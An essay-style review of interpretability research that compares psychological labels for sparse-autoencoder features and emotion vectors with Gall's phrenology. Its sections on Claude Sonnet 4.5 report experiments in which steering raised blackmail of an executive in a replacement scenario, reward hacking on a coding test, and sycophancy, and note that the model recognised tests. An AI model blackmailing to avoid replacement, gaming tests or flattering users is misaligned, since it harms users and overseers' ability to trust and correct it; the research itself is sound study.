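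But the classifier produced most of these figures. The experts put only 18 to 24 per cent of the features they judged by hand in the group with no common pattern, while the totals after automatic sorting were around 45 per cent. These figures need not agree, because the system deliberately showed the experts ambiguous cases. But the automatic sorting was also poor. One of the researchers, with help from a language model, spent more time on 233 of the features to set a standard for comparison. Measured by agreement with that standard, where 1 is perfect, the experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three experts gave 0.62. The study therefore supports the claim that many features lack a clear pattern better than it supports any exact percentage.

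Kim and colleagues tried replacing the experts with cut-offs on the automatic scores. This method recognised only a tenth of the features that had no common pattern and rated 58 per cent of them well explained, which is a reason not to let language models check their own labels.

### Splitting and absorption

Some labels fail because of how the autoencoder divides up what the model represents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using a simple property, the first letter of a word. Language models can usually name that letter, and researchers can check the answer without arguing about what the concept means. The team searched Gemma 2 2B, a smaller relative of the model above, for features that were active on all words beginning with a given letter.

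One autoencoder had two features for the letter L, one for words with a small l and one for words with a capital. This is feature splitting, in which a larger or differently trained autoencoder has several narrow features where another has a broad one. It does little harm, since both features have an obvious meaning and a researcher can add them together. The two narrow features are better than one broad feature only if capitals matter to the researcher's question.

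One feature was active on most words beginning with S, scoring 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on all of them and no others. But it was not active on "short". A different feature, which responded to "short" in its various spellings, was active instead. When Chanin and colleagues switched that feature off, the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short" fell sharply. After they removed only the part of the feature that lay along the direction for S, switching off the remainder made little difference. The feature for "short" had taken over indicating the first letter, an effect they call feature absorption.

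This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let s be the direction for words beginning with S, and w the direction for whatever else is special about "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles, and the activity at "short" is s + w. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs a strength of 1 for both, so the penalty is 2λ. If one feature points along s + w instead, it can rebuild the same activity alone with a strength of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both methods are equally accurate, so training favours the single feature and leaves the feature for S silent on that word.

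Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial example with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another, as "short" occurs only with an initial S. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing an autoencoder's size or penalty did not remove it.

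The exceptions are hard to notice because each label looks right on its own. One expert in the study by Kim and colleagues compared a feature active on "station", "static" and "Stanford" with another active only on "state". The label for "state" was accurate. Only the comparison showed that the first feature covered words beginning with "sta" except "state". Someone who used a feature to catch every text of a certain kind could miss some in the same way, without warning.

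### Why the features are not a unique set

Leask and colleagues call a set of features "canonical" if it is the only such set, leaves nothing out, and contains no feature that divides into smaller ones. An autoencoder's features would be the basic units of a network's activity if they met all three conditions. The researchers tested the idea mainly on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, with eight autoencoders for the same layer. The smallest had 768 features and the largest had 98,304.

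The researchers first moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If adding a feature helped the smaller one rebuild the activity more accurately, the feature had supplied something missing. If it made the result less accurate, the feature had repeated what was already there. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. The smallest had therefore left things out, such as a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure".

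Larger sets have a different problem. A network might represent an object's colour and shape, with three possible colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every object, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger autoencoder can instead learn nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. This lowers the penalty, as it did with "short", but the longer list hides that colour and shape vary independently. Consistent with this example, Leask and colleagues found that some features in their larger autoencoders each resembled several features in a smaller one.

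They then trained another autoencoder on the feature directions to see whether these were sums of something simpler. A feature for Albert Einstein broke up into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test the parts, they gave a language model the labels of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature's label from five options. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of a thousand features, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

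This shows that many features are related in ways people can recognise, but it is weaker evidence that the parts are more basic than the features. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the feature directions. Some look accidental, such as the part for Californian cities in a feature for the Android operating system. A direction can also equal a sum of others without the network ever building it from them. Leask and colleagues do not claim to have found the true units, and say they are uncertain whether any exist.

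If they are right, there is no single correct number of coffee features in a model. The number depends partly on how large an autoencoder the researchers trained and how heavily they penalised active features. Hu and colleagues cite a more encouraging result, that autoencoders trained separately on the same activity may learn different individual features that still lie in the same wider regions of the space. So there may be a stable coffee region even if there is no fixed way to divide it into features.

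### Whether features account for everything

Even a complete set of accurate feature labels would explain a network only if the network's activity consisted entirely of such features. Some researchers who work on sparse autoencoders doubt that it does. They accept that networks represent many things as directions, and there is now good evidence for this. But it does not follow that networks represent everything this way, or that each direction has a meaning that can be stated on its own.

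A computer program that repeats a step ten times has to count the repetitions. A network might have a feature that does a similar job, and the count would correspond to nothing in the text. A model labeling this feature from the texts that activate it would find no pattern or invent one. To understand the feature, a researcher would have to know the procedure it belongs to. Some of the features without a common pattern in the study by Kim and colleagues could be of this sort, and they allow that features that matter for the output may need their own category.

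A system can also act on something it does not represent anywhere. A bacterium behaves in ways that tend to spread its genes, but no part of it represents that goal. The chess program AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it prefers a move because the positions that follow turn out better on average, it may contain no feature that represents that reason. A language model is not known to contain such a search, so the example shows only that such cases are possible, but that is enough to refute the general principle that a system must have a feature for whatever it does.

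The best reply is to give up the strong assumption and defend features as tools. Leask and colleagues take this view and advise researchers to try autoencoders of several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. For example, the coffee feature in layer 18 picked out texts about coffee and changed what the model wrote. Neither result requires the feature to be a basic unit or the rest of the network to consist of features.

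This is a good answer for a researcher who wants to find something in a network, but not for one who wants to prove that something is absent. Some researchers have proposed making models safe by listing all their features and checking that none is dangerous. If they found a feature that was active when a model deceived people, and steering it reduced the deceit, they would have learned something useful even if their list was incomplete. If they found no such feature, they could not conclude that the model never deceives anyone. The autoencoder might have left the feature out or absorbed parts of it into others, or the model might be able to deceive without a feature for it.

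## Whether human psychological labels for features repeat Gall's error

Gall started with words for human character and looked for the part of the brain that matched each one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic also started with a list of words when they looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models. Their evidence is far better than Gall's, so their study is a fair test of how far the comparison holds.

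### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The list has 171 words, from "afraid" to "worthless". Most name passing feelings, but others name bodily states such as "sleepy", situations such as "trapped", and traits such as "lazy" and "patient". Some are close to the old faculties. "Kind" and "compassionate" correspond to benevolence, "greedy" to acquisitiveness, "proud" to pride, and "obstinate" to firmness. "Hope" is also the name of an organ that Spurzheim added.

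Sofroniew and colleagues made a vector for each word by a careful version of the averaging method:

1. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, or 205,200 stories in all. The prompt banned the word itself and its direct synonyms, so the emotion had to appear in what the characters did, felt and said.
2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activity over each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
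3. They averaged the results for each word and subtracted the average across all the words.
4. They removed from each vector the directions along which the model's activity varied most when it read neutral dialogues.

Every topic occurs with every word, so the vector for "afraid" cannot simply be a vector for burglaries or eviction notices. The vectors were also active in the right places in documents unrelated to the stories. In one test, a user told the model how much of a painkiller they had taken. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, with the rest of the message unchanged, activity along the "afraid" vector increased.

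The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They wrote 64 activities, asked the model to choose between every pair, and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then steered the model with a vector while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity chosen half the time against some alternative would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and about 15 per cent with "hostile".

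Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one scenario, it plays an email assistant and reads company emails showing that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised this scenario as a test. In another scenario, the model has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is possible without cheating. It can cheat by using a shortcut that works only for the lists in the test. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

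| Steering (strength 0.05) | Blackmail | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The strength is a fraction of the usual size of the model's activity, so these are large effects from fairly small changes.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. They give emotions no special status and think a similar method would extract many other concepts, including hunger and physical soreness. They found that a vector is active when its emotion matters to the words the model is reading or about to write, whether the emotion belongs to the user, the assistant or somebody in a story. The vectors do not persistently follow the state of any one character. When they replaced the human and the assistant in their dialogues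 with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got very similar vectors.

This last finding shows that the vectors differ from Gall's faculties. His faculty of kindness was a lasting trait of one person, but the vector for "kind" can be active in a sentence about a nurse and inactive in the next sentence, about the thief who robs her.

### The argument from the method's generality

The comparison with Gall raises a worry about the list of words. Call a vector "working" if it is active on texts that express its concept, and if adding it shifts what the model writes towards that concept. The worry can then be stated as an argument:

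1. The averaging method gives a working vector for almost any concept that human text expresses.
2. Rival lists of mental kinds consist of concepts that human text expresses.
3. The method would therefore work about equally well for each rival list.
4. A result that we would get whichever list was right does not favour one list over another.
5. The method's success with emotion words therefore does not show that the model's processing divides along the lines of those words.

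Suppose the method succeeds for 95 per cent of the words on a list that matches how the model works, and for 90 per cent of the words on a list that does not. If someone thinks a list is 50 per cent likely to be right, seeing the method succeed with one word from it should raise that probability only to about 51 per cent. The same success would be much stronger evidence if the method failed for most words on a wrong list.

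This argument applies to the list of 171 words as a whole, not to individual vectors. The vector for "desperate" changed how often the model cheated, and it would still do so if the other 170 words were badly chosen. The argument counts against readers who conclude from 171 working vectors that a machine's psychology has 171 parts. It does not refute Sofroniew and colleagues, who never claim that their words are the right way to divide up the model.

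Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) state a broader version of the worry in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*. To make a large model understandable, researchers have to replace it with something simpler, such as a set of features or a diagram. The simpler version needs categories, which the researchers often supply, and people may then mistake these categories for the model's own.

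### Bloom's taxonomy and NeuroCogMap

Experiments can test the premise that the method works for almost any concept, and researchers have tried similar methods on lists that are not about emotion. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) summarise tests on hundreds of concepts. In one set of 113 tasks, researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's activity to tell, for example, whether a tweet was happy or whether a name belonged to a basketball player, which is not a plausible unit of the model's mind.

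In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) used Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational questions into six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. They took 1,128 questions that other people had already sorted, 188 for each level, and recorded the activity of four models at the end of each question. They then used a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the level from this activity. It was right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

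Much of this could come from wording, since "define" suggests remembering and "design" suggests creating. Raimondi and Gabbrielli therefore trained classifiers on the text alone. One using word frequencies reached 73 per cent, and one using a standard numerical summary of the sentence reached 62 per cent. The models' activity contains more information about the level than these simple measures do. However, word frequencies ignore word order, so phrasing may explain some of the remaining difference. The probe also tended to confuse "apply" with "create", probably because both kinds of question often give an instruction.

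The probe's other mistakes were mostly between neighbouring levels. Raimondi and Gabbrielli take this as a sign that the models represent the levels in order. But teachers also find neighbouring levels hard to tell apart, so some of these questions may be borderline. The level is also a property of the question, so a model may recognise that a question calls for analysis without doing any analysis.

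Raimondi and Gabbrielli also tried steering one model towards "create", and judged the result mainly by the probe's rating of the model's activity, which rose by 1 to 1.5 levels on average. The method nearly guarantees such a rise, because they had pushed the activity in a direction that separates the levels. At high steering strengths, the rating kept rising while the model began to repeat words and lose coherence. They acknowledge that a change in the probe's rating is not enough to show that the model reasons at a higher level.

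Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, worked partly in the opposite direction, grouping sparse autoencoder features that responded to similar tasks before deciding what the groups meant. They tried between 10 and 300 groups and settled on 270, which they call parcels, the term brain scientists use for areas of the cortex. They then described what each parcel does, linked the parcels to abilities drawn from the literature, and sorted those abilities into four layers inspired by Bloom: perception, representation, abstraction and application.

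The parcels have better support than the layers. Descriptions of the parcels predicted which new texts would activate them better than descriptions based on random groups, single neurons or keywords. Suppressing the parcels linked to an ability also hurt the model's performance more than suppressing unrelated ones. To test the layers, Sun and colleagues checked whether a parcel's description was more similar to the description of its own layer than to those of the other three. It was for the three lower layers, and the top layer showed the same tendency. But this test only compares the layers with one another, and a different set of four might also have passed.

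They also trained small models on artificial tasks and found that practice at looking up facts improved reasoning that combined two facts more than extra practice at the reasoning itself did. This is good evidence that some abilities build on others, but it would fit almost any ranking that puts recall below reasoning, including Bloom's.

Bloom places "apply" third of six levels, below "analyse", while NeuroCogMap places "application" at the top of its four layers, above "abstraction". The two words may not mean quite the same thing, and the researchers mostly used different models. Still, each team found support for its own scheme, and neither tested it against the other's. We would expect this if the method finds support for almost any sensible list.

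The method can fail, however. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to detect a character's lasting emotion, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues of this kind, and it identified hidden emotions in new dialogues of the same sort 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent by guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. The premise is therefore safer for concepts that a text expresses at the point where researchers measure the activity than for lasting states that the text leaves unexpressed.

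### Spurzheim's list as a thought experiment

A follower of Spurzheim could apply the same method to Spurzheim's list by asking a language model for 1,200 stories about acquisitive characters, 1,200 about destructive ones, and so on through philoprogenitiveness and veneration. Nobody seems to have done this, but the outcome is not hard to guess.

She would probably get a working vector for every organ. The vector for veneration would be active on prayers, and steering with it would make the model write more reverently. Similar organs would have similar vectors, with destructiveness close to combativeness and benevolence close to the love of offspring. If she plotted them, the pleasant faculties would probably lie on one side and the unpleasant ones on the other. She could publish the plot as evidence that phrenology was right about the structure of the mind, even if it was wrong about the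 skull.

Acquisitiveness shows why a working vector would prove so little. Suppose the model represents storing food, saving money and stealing along three directions, s, m and t, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that they have nothing in common. If a third of the stories are about each, the average points along s + m + t, and the vector of length 1 in this direction is

v = (s + m + t) / √3

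Activity along s also counts as activity along v, at 1/√3 (about 0.58) of its strength, and the same is true of m and t. By comparison, a random direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions would typically overlap with s by less than 0.02. The vector for acquisitiveness would therefore be clearly active on squirrels, misers and thieves, and steering with it would push the model towards all three. The vector would work even though the faculty was only a name for three unrelated things.

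A rival could do the same with the four temperaments of ancient medicine. Novelists have written about sanguine, choleric, melancholic and phlegmatic people for centuries, so a model will have learned how such characters behave, and the rival's four vectors would work too. Since the phrenologist and her rival would each have a complete set of working vectors, the vectors would give no reason to prefer one list to the other.

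Sofroniew and colleagues have in effect done part of this experiment. Their 171 words included "kind", "greedy", "proud" and "obstinate". They made vectors for these words by the same method as for "afraid" and "sad", and that method does not distinguish traits from feelings.

A real comparison would have to allow some lists to do worse than others. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) does something like this, but with models' word associations rather than their internal activity. The researchers collected word associations from people and models, used a program to group the words by these associations, and compared the groups with the Big Five personality traits, a theory about stereotypes and a theory about moral values. The agreement was modest but better than chance, and the groups only partly recovered the theories' categories. Because the groups came from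 the associations rather than the theories, a theory could fail to match them. But the three theories cover different subjects, so they are not direct rivals.

### Likenesses and differences

The table sets Gall's procedure beside the emotion study.

| | Gall | Emotion study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the list | Everyday words for character | Everyday words for emotions, and some traits |
| Cases | People with a reputation for the trait | Stories written to show the emotion |
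| Comparison cases | Some examples, but no counts | Stories for the other 170 words, on the same topics |
| What they measured | The outside of the skull | The model's activity itself |
| Intervention | None | Steering |
| Contrary results | Mostly explained away | Published, including a failed classifier |
| Claim about each word | It names an independent faculty with its own organ | It has a direction, which overlaps with others |

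Most of the differences between the emotion study and Gall's work favour the study, but they are differences in measurement and testing, which do not by themselves correct a list of categories. The main similarity is where the two lists came from.

Gall also claimed more about his list than Sofroniew and colleagues do about theirs. He described his faculties as independent, whereas the emotion vectors for related words such as "afraid" and "anxious" have similar directions. The researchers sort the words into ten groups, but they could have chosen any number. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used the same 171 words and ten groups with Google's Gemma 2 27B. He recovered recognisable families of emotions, but about a third of the words changed groups when he repeated the sorting from a different random start. So these vectors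 do not establish how many basic emotions there are either.

### Whether steering answers the worry

Gall could only compare heads, while researchers can change a network and watch what happens. This gives them better evidence than finding a direction alone. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models one person's answers to a personality questionnaire and had them complete a different one as that person would. They found directions inside the models that matched psychological scales, most clearly in larger models trained to follow instructions, but they note that this does not establish that the answers depend on those directions.

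The changes in blackmail and cheating are much better evidence, because they followed from steering. They show that the direction for "desperate" affects behaviour, but "desperate" may not be the best name for what it contributes. A vector for "running out of time" or "nothing left to lose" might overlap with it heavily and have the same effects.

The preference test leaves a similar doubt. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model while it read the description of an activity. Adding "hostile" might make the model hostile to formatting data, or it might make the activity seem hostile. Either would lower the score, but only the first resembles an emotion in the model. They rightly examine in an appendix how steering affects the model's understanding of the options.

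Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing rival directions in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*. They made vectors for eight emotions in two small models from the Qwen family, then removed the part of the models' activity that lay along them. The models became worse at judging whether a tweet was positive or negative. Removing any part of the activity may do some damage, so the researchers also removed random sets of directions, adjusting the strength so that both removals changed the activity by the same amount.

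On 600 tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.39 percentage points (about fourteen tweets) more than removing random directions did. In the larger model the difference was 1.10 points (about seven tweets). On film reviews the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Khan and colleagues conclude that the results do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. They add that the drop in accuracy might come from losing information about positive and negative sentiment that other directions share. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because they seldom have anything to do with the task.

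Their models are far smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the task was judging tweets rather than blackmail, so these results do not undermine the larger study. But they show that much of an apparent effect can disappear when researchers compare it with the effect of a disturbance of the same size.

### Models trained on human text

Psychological labels are easier to defend for a language model's features than for parts of a brain, because the model learns by predicting what people write, and people often write about greed, kindness and fear. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing anger helps the model predict the next sentence. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor who has to get inside a character. When the model plays the assistant, what it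 has learned about characters affects what the assistant does.

This is a strong reason to expect everyday concepts inside a language model, and Gall had no such reason to expect them in the cortex. But it is also a reason to accept the argument from generality, which makes any particular list harder to defend. People have written about the temperaments, the deadly sins and the signs of the zodiac as well as about emotions, and a model that predicts all this text well should have learned something about each of them.

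Some of the order among the emotion vectors may also come from the words themselves rather than from the model's processing of them. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion was and, after that, in how intense it was, as people's own ratings of emotions do. They expected that even a simple numerical representation of the words might show this. Hollowell checked this in Gemma, using the fixed vector that the model looks up for each token before any layer processes it. The main axis of these vectors had a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.72 about two thirds of the way through the model. The correlation for intensity rose more, from 0.18 to 0.67, so the model's processing had added a good deal there.

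Results can also depend partly on the stories used to find the vectors. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports emotion vectors in two other models, using stories from two writers, both language models. Pleasantness appeared clearly in both models tested, but the correlation for intensity reached 0.45 with one writer's stories and stayed below 0.21 with the other's.

Anthropic's best argument for the labels is practical. Saying that the model is acting "desperate" identifies a measurable pattern that affects behaviour. People who refused to use such words might overlook the behaviour or fail to understand it. This is a good reason to keep the word as a working label, just as a weather forecaster can use "storm" without thinking that storms are a basic kind in physics.

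### Representing benevolence and having it

Even if "kind" is an accurate label for a vector, the model may represent kindness without being kind. A novelist needs a clear idea of cruelty to write a convincing torturer, but doesn't need to be cruel. The emotion vectors resemble the novelist's ideas in that they apply to any character in the text.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) draws the distinction for emotions, arguing that the strongest current evidence concerns emotion concepts and not complete artificial emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds a comparison with animals. Fear changes what an animal attends to, how fast it decides and what it is motivated to do. The vectors change the model's output, but the researchers have not seen them reorganise the rest of its processing in this way.

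Steering with "loving" shows that the representation can differ greatly from benevolence. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from someone who believed their paintings predicted the future and was now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model disagreed politely and suggested ways to test the belief. Steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a profound gift and encouraged the person to go on, which a benevolent friend would not have done. In general, steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users when it should not have, and steering away from them made it harsher.

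The vector therefore has a clearer effect on how warmly the model writes than on how well it treats people. Calling it the model's organ of benevolence would be a mistake, and Gall's Viennese family may have made the same one by calling their servant good because he was agreeable.

The distinction between representing a trait and having it only partly defends the labels. It supports the modest claim that the model represents kindness. But Sofroniew and colleagues also claim that the representations influence the assistant's conduct, and they call this "functional emotions", which invites a stronger reading. Anyone who uses the label to explain conduct needs to show what the representation contributes to it.

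### Features that nobody listed

Researchers can also avoid starting from a list of labels. Sparse autoencoders find features before anyone names them, and Peng and colleagues argue that this is their best use. They distinguish tasks that start from a known concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, from tasks that look for an unknown one, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. Simpler methods beat autoencoders in large tests of the first kind, but researchers can't use them directly for the second because those methods require a concept specified in advance.

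Gall started from people's reputations, so he had no way to do this. An autoencoder might show that a model treats two emotions alike, or divides one emotion in a way no language does. Agreement between the two approaches would also be informative. Sofroniew and colleagues cite an earlier study in which autoencoder features for emotions were also organised by pleasantness and intensity, although nobody had built the features from a list of emotion words.

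However, an unlisted concept still needs a label in human words. By "unknown", Peng and colleagues mostly mean that the researcher did not know which concept would answer the question, not that the concept was new to everyone. NeuroCogMap also brings back human categories because, although its parcels came from unlabelled features, its list of abilities came from the literature.

### Which fault each kind of claim risks

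Gall's list has four faults. He mistook traits for operations, explained behaviour circularly, grouped things with different causes, and drew boundaries according to moral or social interests. Psychological labels for network features risk different faults depending on what people use them to claim.

| Claim | Main risk |
|---|---|
| "The model is kind because it has a kindness feature" | A trait taken for an operation |
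| "It cheated because it was desperate" | Circular explanation |
| "These parcels are the robustness ability" | Different causes under one name |
| "This is the blackmail direction" | Boundaries that follow social interests |

The claim that desperation explains the cheating is circular only if the cheating is the evidence for the desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues avoid this because they identified the vector from stories unrelated to programming. Gall's claim about the convolution at the temple also avoided this circularity. Judging a push towards "create" by a probe trained on the same levels is much closer to being circular.

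NeuroCogMap's definition of robustness shows the risk of grouping different abilities under one label. It covers keeping to the same meaning, making steady decisions and resisting attacks. A model might do one of these well and another badly for unrelated reasons.

The blackmail test shows how a social category can distort a measurement. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model most strongly away from "calm", it often emailed the whole company about the affair instead of threatening the executive. They did not count this as blackmail, because the model had not offered him its silence in exchange for anything. Anyone looking only at the blackmail rate would think the behaviour had improved at that point, a problem the researchers noticed and reported. "Blackmail" is a good category for a court, but one change inside the model apparently produced both blackmail and conduct that doesn't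 count as blackmail.

Claiming only that the model represents an emotion is much less risky, because it doesn't imply that the emotion is an operation or that it explains anything. The main danger is the third fault, since averaging over stories gives one vector even when the emotion word covers several things.

### Evidence that would decide

Researchers would have more than practical reasons to accept a list of labels if it predicted new cases better than its rivals did. For "desperate", a rival label might be "about to fail with few options left". The two labels usually apply together, so researchers would need texts where only one applies. In one story, a chess player with no good moves calmly accepts that she has lost. In another, a man is frantic with loneliness although nothing is about to end. If the vector were active for the man and not for the chess player, "desperate" would be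 the better label.

Whole lists can be compared in the same way, provided that each has the same number of entries or is penalized for extra ones. A list with a single entry, running from good to bad, might have explained the preference results nearly as well as the 171 words. Across the 35 vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues tried, the effect of steering closely followed how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences, and the vectors that raised scores were mostly the pleasant ones.

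Blackmail is different, because both "happy" and "sad" made it less common. The researchers point out that a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant cannot explain this. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and in those runs the model showed few moral doubts. "Angry" increased it at low strength, but at high strength the model exposed the affair and so lost its leverage. These results favour a list that distinguishes between unpleasant emotions, but they do not show that emotion words make the distinctions better than, say, a list of situations would.

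Testing for separate effects would also help decide which words deserve separate entries. Researchers could steer with "kind", "compassionate" and "loving", and measure how helpful, flattering and honest the model is. They would need controls like those of Khan and colleagues, with equal-sized changes along both rival and random directions. If all three vectors had the same effects, the test would give us no reason to distinguish the words. If "compassionate" increased help without increasing flattery, and "loving" did the reverse, we would have a reason to keep those two words separate.

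Neither kind of evidence would show what the model does with a representation. To explain that, researchers need an account of the model's operations. They might propose that some layers estimate how many acceptable ways of finishing a task remain, and that later layers give less weight to the rules as that estimate falls. This account uses no emotion words, and it could be proved wrong in ways that "the model was desperate" could not. It predicts that raising the estimate would stop the cheating even when the text still sounded frantic.

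The label "desperate" may cover more than one operation. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards it on the adding task, the model cheated more, but its reasoning could read as calm and methodical. Steering away from "calm" also made it cheat, this time with outbursts in capital letters. The model's tone can therefore differ even when its behaviour is the same. If researchers found one change that affected only the cheating and another that affected only the tone, they should replace the label with two.
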